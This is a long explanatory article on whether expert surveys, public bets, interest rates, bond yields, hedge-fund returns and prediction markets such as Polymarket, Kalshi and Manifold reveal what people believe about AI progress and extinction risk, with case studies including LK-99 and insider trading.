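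The panel's short-term forecasts already look too cautious. Panelists predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, wrote in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated* that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI's abilities. He thought the evidence was less clear for their forecasts of AI's effects on society, and he hopes to use LEAP to identify the people who forecast AI best.

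Experts' estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast it improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

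To combine the two figures, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) points out that the survey actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and her answer would then be reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

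In the same 2026 survey, experts gave even odds that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. The order didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models.

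## Do share prices and interest rates already answer the question?

Prediction markets on AI are tiny compared with the markets for shares and government bonds, where investors stake trillions of dollars on the next few decades. Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan think that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would invest or borrow differently if they really believed it. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the EA Forum that low interest rates show investors expect little from AI in the near future, good or bad.

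### Shorting the market

Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Cowen, who regards a portfolio as a set of bets, has repeatedly asked people worried about AI why they aren't short the stock market. In August 2026 the writer Tom Chivers answered that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so shorting would probably lose him money, and that if AI kills everyone instead, he won't be able to collect.

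Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put to sell at 70 during the next year costs $1. If AI causes a panic and the index falls to 40, the owner can buy at 40 and sell at 70, for a profit of $29 after the cost of the put. If the index stays above 70, the owner loses the $1.

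Staking $1 to win $29 implies a probability of about 3%, so the put is a good bet for someone who thinks there is more than a 3% chance of a crash that deep within the year, with time left to collect the winnings. This chance is different from her p(doom), since she might think AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and only a 1% chance of crashing the market first.

Cowen thinks most of the bad AI scenarios include a period of alarm when put options would pay off. Someone objected on Twitter that AI would already control all infrastructure by the time people started to worry. Cowen replied in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that his critic was already worried, and that more evidence of danger should persuade others, including investors. If it won't persuade anyone, Cowen asks why the critic is so sure. The blog Strange Loop Canon similarly argues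 that an investor with an unusual opinion makes money when others adopt it, but some people who expect doom are convinced that nobody will until everyone drops dead.

This is a good argument against a catastrophe that surprises everybody, but alarm about AI need not push share prices down, because AI companies could earn more every year while their systems became more dangerous. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy. They suggested shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or a job at Anthropic paid partly in stock. Some recommend call options on index funds, which pay off if the market rises quickly. He thinks an investor can treat the worriers and the optimists as one group, since both expect AI to be extremely powerful, unlike people who think AI is a bubble.

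Cowen gives little credit for such purchases because shares tend to earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. He thinks only short positions "reveal your true soul". His objection is fair for shares but not for the call options, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. Still, buying calls shows only that the buyer expects a boom, and Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' advice looks so much like the optimists'.

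### Borrowing for the last days

Caplan thinks "AI doomers" who took their own view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years. When he announced his 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn, he said he had never met one who claimed to be doing this.

How much a pessimist should want to borrow depends on how soon she expects extinction. If she sees a 50% chance of it within five years, spread evenly, she should be willing to pay about 15 percentage points more interest a year, because 2^(1/5) is 1.15. That could justify a lot of debt. But the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate ended with a median forecast of 20% by 2100. Even if all of that risk fell in the next 20 years, it would justify only 1.1 points more interest a year. Someone with that belief might sensibly save a little less for retirement, but Caplan wouldn't be able to see the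 difference.

Ordinary loans also suit the purpose badly, even for pessimists who, unlike Colbourn, can get them. Someone with a five-year loan at 10%, repaid monthly, will have repaid about three quarters of the principal after four years.

Defenders of the worriers also point to the Cold War, when many people feared a nuclear war but kept paying into pensions. Few would now call them hypocrites. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish did find a few papers in which people who thought such a war more likely saved less, though the three considered this evidence weak. If those papers are right, fear led people to save less but not to live as though the world were ending.

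### Why rates should rise

Chow and his co-authors look at what all savers do together, so they don't need to know how any particular pessimist lives. They do this using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation.

Suppose a worker expects to be 30% richer next year. If each doubling of wealth matters equally to her, a dollar next year will be worth only 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it is worth to her now. She won't lend a dollar unless she gets back $1.30, plus a little for having to wait. At any lower rate, she would rather borrow and spend some of her future wealth now. If everyone expects the same, many people will want to borrow and hardly any will want to lend, so the interest rate will rise until enough people are willing to lend.

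Fear of extinction has the same effect for a different reason. A saver who may not be alive to collect wants a higher return, or prefers to spend her money now. Economists combine the two effects in a short equation:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The number *σ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and *ρ* measures how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people fear a 5% chance of extinction each year, *ρ* rises to about 6% and the interest rate to about 8%.

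Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%, and earlier that year the rate had been below zero. In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues built a simple model of how interest rates would change if investors expected transformative AI. In their model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Then either everyone dies, with a 15% chance, or growth jumps to 30%, with an 85% chance. If investors expect no such AI, the 30-year real rate is 2.8%. The table shows how much the rate rises when they expect it by various dates.

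| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from the start of 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The real rates in their data had never been above 5%. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and did not think it particularly likely even within 30 to 50 years.

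The conclusion about the next ten years is much safer than the longer-term one. In the model, a 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 points to the rate, and the 30-year rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response. Even without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%, an error of more than a point. It also predicts similar rates for a boom and a disaster. Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

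Some history supports the theory. In America, Britain, Canada and Australia, growth has tended to be faster in the decade or more after real rates were higher, though nobody has data on growth of 30%. The evidence about death comes from individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The three turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and its 2026 version reports that real rates are higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

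AI has advanced a great deal since the original post, and forecasters now expect general AI much sooner. If investors shared the mid-2026 Metaculus median for its arrival, and expected it to bring 30% growth or extinction immediately, the model implies that interest rates would be at least 13 percentage points above normal. Rates had come nowhere near that level by March 2026. In an interview that month, published by the Mercatus Center as *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Investors may disbelieve the forecasters, or they may accept their dates for AI but expect it to change the economy slowly.

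Anyone who thinks investors are wrong can bet that rates will rise. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value, with longer-term bonds losing more. The post estimates that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of roughly 20-year bonds by 60%. The estimate uses a rule of thumb that exaggerates the effect of large changes. A single payment due in 20 years would lose about 44%, which is still a big profit for anyone who has shorted it. Paul Christiano, who lost the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, has written that he was short 30-year government bonds. The trade fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors have noticed anything, but borrowing at low interest rates and spending the money on AI safety works even then.

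### Can investors price something unprecedented?

Low rates are evidence about AI only if somebody with a lot of money has thought about AI and interest rates together. Share prices reflect careful research because a fund gets rich if it correctly guesses which company will succeed. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that nobody earns a living by working out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending, since the only use for the answer is to tell clients to spend their savings. An investor who works out the answer herself can also spend more, but one person's spending won't move the price of government debt.

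The three economists trust markets more than this, and they cite a case from 1954. After America announced its hydrogen bomb tests, shares in companies that produced lithium rose by 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals hardly moved. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from these prices that the bomb contained lithium, which was secret. But investors who guessed right about lithium could sell their shares at a profit within months. Someone who correctly predicts extinction will never be able to do that, and someone who correctly predicts a boom thirty years away must wait a long time for others to agree. Interest rates are therefore better evidence against a boom that becomes obvious within a few years than against a sudden catastrophe.

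### Bond yields when a new model comes out

One can check whether interest rates move when AI improves, rather than whether they are high or low. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the yields on American government bonds, the returns investors earn by buying at the current price. An early version used 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model.

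They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. Because many of these periods overlapped, they used a regression to separate each release's effect from the others'. Then they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, to see how often chance would produce changes as large.

Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Changes this large were unlikely to be luck over the 15 days on each side of a release. The evidence was weaker over the full 30 days once the researchers allowed for having tested many kinds of bond. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the Metaculus date for general AI moved closer, but not around the other 13, where it moved further away. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern.

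The result is surprising because good news about AI should have raised yields, whether investors hoped for growth or feared extinction. In the standard theory, the fall in yields implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, answers its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI. Both could be true, since investors can pay attention to every new model and decide each time that a transformation is less likely than they thought.

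The sizes are hard to believe, though. Unless expectations recovered between releases, thirty of them would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of what Americans normally get. If the change was in the chance of an extreme outcome, it would have fallen by nearly 3 points a year, so investors must have started by thinking extinction or limitless abundance at least 3% likely every year. The low rates of 2022 don't fit that. Something is probably wrong with the standard theory, and economists have proposed several repairs:

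- **Unequal gains.** In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, the people who rely on safe bonds can expect to consume less, so they save more. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that a race to own wealth before AI arrives would push rates up.
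- **Healthier public finances.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. Its debt then becomes safer, and they accept a lower return.
- **New things to buy.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. If AI will one day offer a cure for ageing, for example, people have a reason to save for it even though they expect to be richer.

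Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Any explanation of how AI news affects yields must account for both results. As long as economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, low rates are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

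### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom Chow and his co-authors thanked for comments on their 2023 post, has made a large bet on AI through shares. In June 2024 he published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted enormous spending on chips, data centres and electricity, and started a hedge fund of the same name to profit from it. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, the fund bought shares in companies that would supply the boom and shorted industries that might fall behind because of AI. It gained 47% in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 gained 6%.

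The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* says that he turned $100 million into $40 billion. The fund's two gains together multiply money by about 16, which would turn $100 million into $1.6 billion, so most of the $40 billion must have come from new investors and borrowing.

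In July 2026 the fund lost 67% of its value. It had entered the month with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for every dollar of its own money, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. With those positions, a 35% fall in the shares it owned and a 10% rise in the ones it had shorted would cause a 66% loss. Shares in two of the memory-chip companies it had invested in fell by more than half, and some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness' stock holdings* (2026) reports that the fund had to sell most of its shares to a larger fund, though it kept a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

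AI had not become any less capable that month. The market recovered right after the sale, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, so a fund with the same opinions and no debt could have waited for the recovery. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) calculates that people who invested in January were still 88.5% ahead at the end of September, because £100 first grew to £539 and then shrank to about £189. Those who joined at the end of June had lost 65%, even though the fund's theory about AI was the same.

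The early profits are good evidence that other investors had underestimated spending on AI. They are much weaker evidence of when AGI will come, because companies can buy chips for years while wrongly believing it is close. A famous investor can also move prices himself. Singh (2026) reports in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* that shares in SharonAI, a small computing company that was the fund's largest reported shareholding in September, fell 58% in October. They rose by more than 50% after people read about the company in Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors.

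Good news about AI doesn't reliably raise the share prices of the companies developing it, either. When a researcher at Anthropic announced in November that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic's shares fell. Aschenbrenner wrote that the gap between the AI laboratories and the markets was the widest since ChatGPT. Some predictions in his letter would test his timelines better than the fund's returns do. He expects Claude to be doing 95% of Anthropic's research work by November 2027, and superintelligence to arrive by 2028 unless governments ban it. He also expects bonds to collapse, as Chow and his co-authors would predict, but he has stopped shorting shares.

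## Do these bets and markets measure attention more than knowledge?

SharonAI's shares jumped in November because a famous investor had mentioned the company, although traders learned very little about its computers from the mention. Critics suspect that attention drives much of the betting on AI in the same way. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: people make public bets to get noticed, money goes to whatever is in the news, and prices rise with excitement instead of evidence.

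### Betting to be noticed

A commenter on the EA Forum argued that in communities close to effective altruism, betting brings so much status and attention that a bet is no longer evidence of what the bettor believes. The commenter would put more trust in a bet kept secret until it was settled, and would trust the AI timelines of someone who had made a lot of money betting on AI anonymously.

Greg Colbourn, who took €10,000 from Vasco Grilo in a bet on human extinction, wrote under Grilo's post that "the major motivation is signalling." He wanted a large sum because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and he thought another small one would have less impact. He said betting against effective altruists was "not great" as a signal because most of them already agree that AI is dangerous. He would have preferred to bet against an "e/acc", someone who thinks people should develop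 AI as fast as possible. He would count it as a win if the publicity persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

Publicity changes what an onlooker can infer from the odds. Suppose a bettor stakes $*a* to win $*b*, and the attention is worth $*s* to her whoever wins. She breaks even at the probability *p* for which

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a* + *s* = 0, so *p* = (*a* − *s*) / (*a* + *b*).

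If she stakes $1,000 at even odds and doesn't care about attention, she needs to be 50% sure of winning. If the attention is worth $400 to her, she needs to be only 30% sure, and if it is worth $1,000, she would take the bet even if she were certain to lose. Losing in public is also embarrassing, which raises the confidence she needs, but onlookers don't know by how much. A larger stake would make the bet a better guide to her beliefs if the publicity stayed the same, since $400 of attention barely matters to someone risking $10,000. But Colbourn chose a large stake partly because he expected more people to notice it.

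Other commenters on Grilo's post thought such bets did some harm. One disliked it when people make public bets that lose money on average and present them as statements of belief, but really hope to make up the loss in publicity for their cause. Another agreed and added that this makes it harder to learn from a bet what anybody thinks. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, given his view of the risk and his hopes for his investments.

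The commenter who disliked these bets gave a worse example, which also bothered Ege Erdil. In 2023 the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan promised to pay $1 million for one bitcoin, betting that the price would rise above that within 90 days. He conceded early. To profit from such a rise, he could have spent the same money on 33 bitcoins. At $1.1 million each, they would have been worth about $36 million, while the bet would have earned him $100,000. No belief about bitcoin would make the bet a better investment than buying some. His loss showed that he would pay a great deal for an audience, but people still had to guess what he expected the price to do.

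The critics are therefore right that the odds of a public bet are a poor guide to the bettor's probability. The results are more reliable, because publicity doesn't affect who wins. For example, Caplan's bet on his midterms drew plenty of attention, but that isn't why GPT-4 got an A.

### Money and the news

Most of the money in prediction markets is bet on questions unrelated to AI or anything else rationalists hoped markets would answer. The study of Polymarket and Kalshi in Asterisk attributes roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi to sport, and more than 80% of trading on Polymarket to sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Its author started with about 194,000 markets, most of them from between January 2024 and March 2026. Removing sport, cryptocurrency prices, weather, celebrities and similar subjects left 13,500. He then used AI tools to pick out the markets that might be useful to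 somebody if they were accurate, which left 6,797.

| Possible use | Markets | Money traded | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for risks, such as a war or a bank failure | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics |
| Planning for new policies | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions, such as a TikTok ban |
| Interpreting economic news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | American interest rates (85%) |
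| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (two thirds) |
| Learning something new about AI | Dozens | $25 million | Which company has the best model on a given date |

AI markets attracted less than half a percent of the money in this table, while Astral Codex Ten found that people had bet $686,000 on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in one week of January 2026. Alexander also thought the AI markets' questions were too poor to help anyone make a decision. For example, Kalshi runs a market called "Best AIs this week?", which it settles using Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes instead of by how well they do set tasks. A week is also too short to matter to a company choosing a supplier or an official drafting a law. Alexander listed questions he would rather see, including whether the AI bubble will pop, whether bigger models will lead to AGI, and whether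 AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

Important but unexciting questions can get very inaccurate prices. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended, and they attracted an average of $8,000 each. One was on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in a week that December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave this a 3% chance, and it happened.

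Extra money doesn't reliably make markets more accurate, though. The Asterisk study found a link between trading and accuracy only in markets of 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. The author guesses that popular subjects first attract people who know little about them, and that experts take time to arrive. Trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 American election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026, although the two sites had grown enormously in between. These markets stopped getting more accurate in early 2025.

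The author has an interest in these conclusions. He runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasts, and he ends by predicting that people will soon want to ask only Claude about the future. He also decided which markets were useful, and he didn't count election markets among them because polls already give good odds, although elections are one of the subjects on which markets have done best. But his figure for sport on Kalshi doesn't depend on this judgment, and it is close to the 81% that Alexander gave in January. Alexander put sport at 37% of trading on Polymarket.

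Attention doesn't fully explain which questions get a market. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, compared contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, had 292 contracts and $54.4 million of trading. The civil war in Sudan had four contracts and about $41,000. Nigeria's 2023 presidential election had three contracts and about $4,600, though it was the largest vote on the continent that year. Adegbenro suspected that sites prefer questions they can settle without dispute, so he scored subjects from 0 to 4 on how easily an outsider could word and judge questions about them. Sport scored 3.99 and elections 3.98, while foreign policy scored 1.36 and armed conflict 0.67.

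He then tested the idea on 131 elections, coups, wars and similar events. An event was about 10 percentage points more likely to get a market for each extra point on the scale, after allowing for how much attention it received. The result narrowly missed the standard of proof he had set beforehand, so he reported it as a failure. Contracts on American military action in Venezuela were very hard to judge, but so many people wanted to trade them that the sites listed them anyway. Questions about AI alignment are at least as hard to judge and have fewer eager traders. A weekly ranking of chatbots is easy to settle, which may explain why it gets a market when Alexander's questions don't.

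### From price to headline

Journalists quote markets that are already famous, so more people see those markets' prices. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, linked 173.7 million trades to 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025. They looked for price moves of at least five points that came with a burst of money bet in the same direction. In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. But a market's existing prominence predicted citations almost four times as strongly as the size of the move did. Ibrahim and Zaki can't show that the price moves caused the extra coverage, because news could have caused both.

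They also estimated that it would take between $0.7 million and $1 million to move a price by five points and have a journalist quote the result. The range was the same for obscure and famous markets, since obscure ones are cheaper to move but journalists rarely quote them. Few traders could afford that, but a political campaign or a large company could. The estimate assumes that deliberate trades would have the same effect as the ones in the data, and they found no proof that anybody had moved a price for this purpose.

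Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, argue that a market turns doubtful, self-interested bets into a number that looks neutral, much as a criminal turns dirty money into clean. They describe four steps. Polymarket's staff choose which questions people may bet on. The price then combines bets made for different reasons. The site's main page doesn't show that a few rich traders may have moved the price. Once a question is settled, the page shows only "yes" or "no" and leaves out the arguments about the result.

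A bet may not reflect what the bettor expects to happen. One of the 27 people interviewed said he would bet against his own candidate in an election so that he would at least get some money if she lost. His bet would lower her price even if he thought she was likely to win. Another participant knew that a price of 72% came from "a mess of guesses and incentives", but said that once she saw the number it felt like the truth.

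These interviews are good evidence of how people read prices, but they don't show how inaccurate the prices are. Many participants had little experience of cryptocurrency, and the researchers showed them around the site without asking them to risk any money. If enough other traders bet purely for profit, they will correct the price whenever someone bets as insurance.

### The superconductor that wasn't

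The best argument that prices follow excitement comes from the summer of 2023. On 22 July a South Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, meaning that it carried electricity with no resistance under those conditions. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so this would have been one of the great discoveries of the century. Videos of floating grey specks spread on Twitter while laboratories raced to make their own samples.

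Traders quickly had several markets to choose from, with different wording. Polymarket's *Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?* required two independent replications by the end of the year, and 1,041 people traded about $5 million on it. Manifold's largest market, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), attracted about 6,600 people. Its creator required a convincing demonstration, including zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields, and allowed until the end of 2024.

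On 31 July, Alexander noted in *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that the two biggest markets were within one percentage point of each other on a very difficult question, which he took as an encouraging sign that they were working. One of his readers was amazed to see odds of 25–30% on something that looked like a scam. The price climbed into the 40s on Manifold and into the 40s or 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, but by 28 August it had fallen to 5–10%. Physicists found no superconductivity. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples. Manifold's market settled as "no" in January 2025.

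By the end of August, Alexander had changed his mind about the markets. In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), he wrote that they had "tracked the level of media hype, not the level of expert opinion". The smartest physicists he knew had doubted the claim from the start. He had bet against it himself, and the largest bets against it on Manifold came from superforecasters, the site's most successful traders, and well-known rationalists such as Yudkowsky. As far as he could tell, nobody with a comparable reputation had bet heavily in favour.

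The agreement between markets that reassured him in July was weak evidence, because traders on both sites were reading the same Twitter posts. His own win isn't strong evidence either. A "no" result had a 95% chance if his estimate of 5% was right and a 60% chance if the market's 40% was right, so it was only about 1.6 times as likely under his estimate. His list of famous doubters is more persuasive, but he made it after the price had collapsed, and he admitted that prediction markets are supposed to spare us from comparing reputations.

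An employee of Manifold who made the largest profit on its main LK-99 market agreed that the price had been too high throughout. He said that newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week. He compared this to the 2020 presidential primaries, when Andrew Yang's enthusiastic online supporters drove up his price on PredictIt, an older political betting site. But he also noticed that twice as many people had bet on "yes" as on "no", so a simple vote among the traders would have given LK-99 a 67% chance. The price stayed below 50% because the doubters bet about three times as much each. Traders were more optimistic about LK-99 than physicists were, but less optimistic than people on Twitter. Yudkowsky wrote in *My current LK99 questions* that he joined the argument because people online were confident in LK-99 when traders were not.

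Doubters could have earned enough by betting against LK-99 to justify locking up their money. At a price of 45%, a "no" contract on Polymarket cost 55 cents and would pay $1 within five months if it won. Someone who gave LK-99 a 5% chance expected to make 40 cents, a return of 73%. Alexander thinks the doubters didn't push the price all the way down because there wasn't enough smart money. He had put $100 into Kalshi and would have bet more, but it took too long to get cash into his account, so he made only $30. Newcomers to Manifold didn't face this delay because the site gave them free tokens.

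Manifold told its investors that LK-99 was the largest growth event in its history, bringing 277,000 visitors in 30 days. Changes in the price had become news, which brought in more people. The company said its whole strategy had depended on going viral in this way. A site that grows when its prices make headlines has less reason to mind if excited visitors distort those prices.

One holder of "yes" contracts on Manifold's market kept them to the end. When another user asked why, he said he was "trying to will this into reality".

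### Are popular markets less accurate?

LK-99 is one case, and critics remember it because the market was so wrong. Evidence from many markets is more favourable. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to check how often events happened at each price. He summarises the errors with a slope *b*. Ignoring any general lean towards "yes" or "no",

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

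Prices are right if the slope, *b*, is 1, and too close to 50% if it is larger. On Kalshi, political contracts a week before settlement have a slope of 1.83. A price of 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, so the event has about an 83% chance. By the same formula, an event priced at 30% has about a 17% chance.

Entertainment markets are more accurate than political ones, the opposite of what we might expect if excitement determined prices. Their slopes run from 0.81 to 1.11, much closer to 1 than the slopes in politics. Sport has even keener fans, and its prices are also nearly right in the last week before an event, though earlier prices are too close to 50%. Political prices are the least accurate overall, although political markets have the most trades per market on Kalshi. The largest political trades there are also further from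 the truth than the small ones.

The slope can't rule out excitement completely, because people excited about LK-99 buy "yes". That would create a general lean towards "yes", which Le measures separately. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found a lean of this kind on Manifold, where prices are accurate overall but too high on whether people will achieve their own goals. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers placed random trades on Manifold. These trades moved prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders.

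In sport, traders seem to react too little to dramatic events rather than too much. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied prices during games, where events such as a change of lead are impossible to miss. Prices adjusted to these events fairly quickly in busy markets but didn't move far enough in thin ones. However, sports bettors have seen thousands of lead changes and know roughly what each is worth, while nobody had that kind of experience with room-temperature superconductors or has it with AGI.

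Evidence from elections conflicts on whether more popular markets are more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket forecast the presidential race more accurately than every model based on polls. Kalshi's markets on individual House seats did worse. They were open for only six days and attracted little money, so traders had less reason to do research. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 campaign in which the most accurate site was PredictIt, which had the least trading and tight limits on each bet. Kalshi was right 78% of the time and Polymarket 67%.

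The two papers also rank the large sites differently. In the first, Polymarket had the better score in every state listed, but the papers measured different things. The 67% is how often a market leaned the right way, so a price of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. The sites also didn't ask all the same questions. PredictIt's success shows that a market can do well without huge sums of money, but not that the money made Polymarket worse.

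### A few people who know

Defenders of prediction markets argue, with good reason, that prices can be accurate even if most traders know nothing, because most traders don't set the price. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes his team's study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of them profit consistently, and their trades account for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The other accounts do most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the 3%'s profits.

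A small crowd may be enough if it consists of the right people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets and polls of forecasters were equally good at identifying the best forecasters. It advises managers to find and rely on a small, select group. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute already do something similar when they give more weight to people with good records or recruit superforecasters.

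*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* gives another reason a market needs uninformed traders. They can distort the price, but if they all left, informed traders would earn too little to bother collecting information. Suppose a physicist thinks a discovery has a 5% chance and the price is 40%, so a "no" contract costs 60 cents and is worth 95 cents to her. If few others are trading, she can perhaps spend $200 before the price moves against her, for an expected profit of about $117, which wouldn't pay for a day in the laboratory. If excited newcomers let her spend $50,000, she expects to make about $29,000 and can afford to run the experiment.

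This is Hanson's subsidised market, except that fans of the discovery pay the subsidy instead of a foundation. It works only if the physicist arrives in time and has cash ready. LK-99's price stayed too high for weeks partly because such people were scarce. On a question about AGI in 2040, an expert may have to wait fourteen years for her profit, and the fans who would pay for her research may lose interest long before then.

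### Inside information

Some traders know a great deal because they have inside information. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that this is bad for other traders but good for readers, because insider trading "should only increase accuracy". In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for suspicious bets, such as unusually large ones placed just before an event. The traders they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than luck would explain. Profit was one of the five signs they looked for, which partly explains the high success rate, but they found that the rate was still far beyond what chance would produce.

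In one of their examples, someone seemed to know in advance that OpenAI would launch a web browser. In another, six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting that America would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike by that date.

An outsider would have had about an hour's warning to prepare for the strike, and the price still implied that it was unlikely. This may be typical. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that successful bets on unlikely outcomes were especially common in the last twelve hours of the markets it examined. Some of these traders may have just read the news quickly. Insiders also don't explain why markets are generally accurate. Gomez-Cram's team flagged 1,950 suspicious accounts that moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar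 as skilled traders did. But according to crypto.news, the team found that these accounts traded on too few events to matter much overall.

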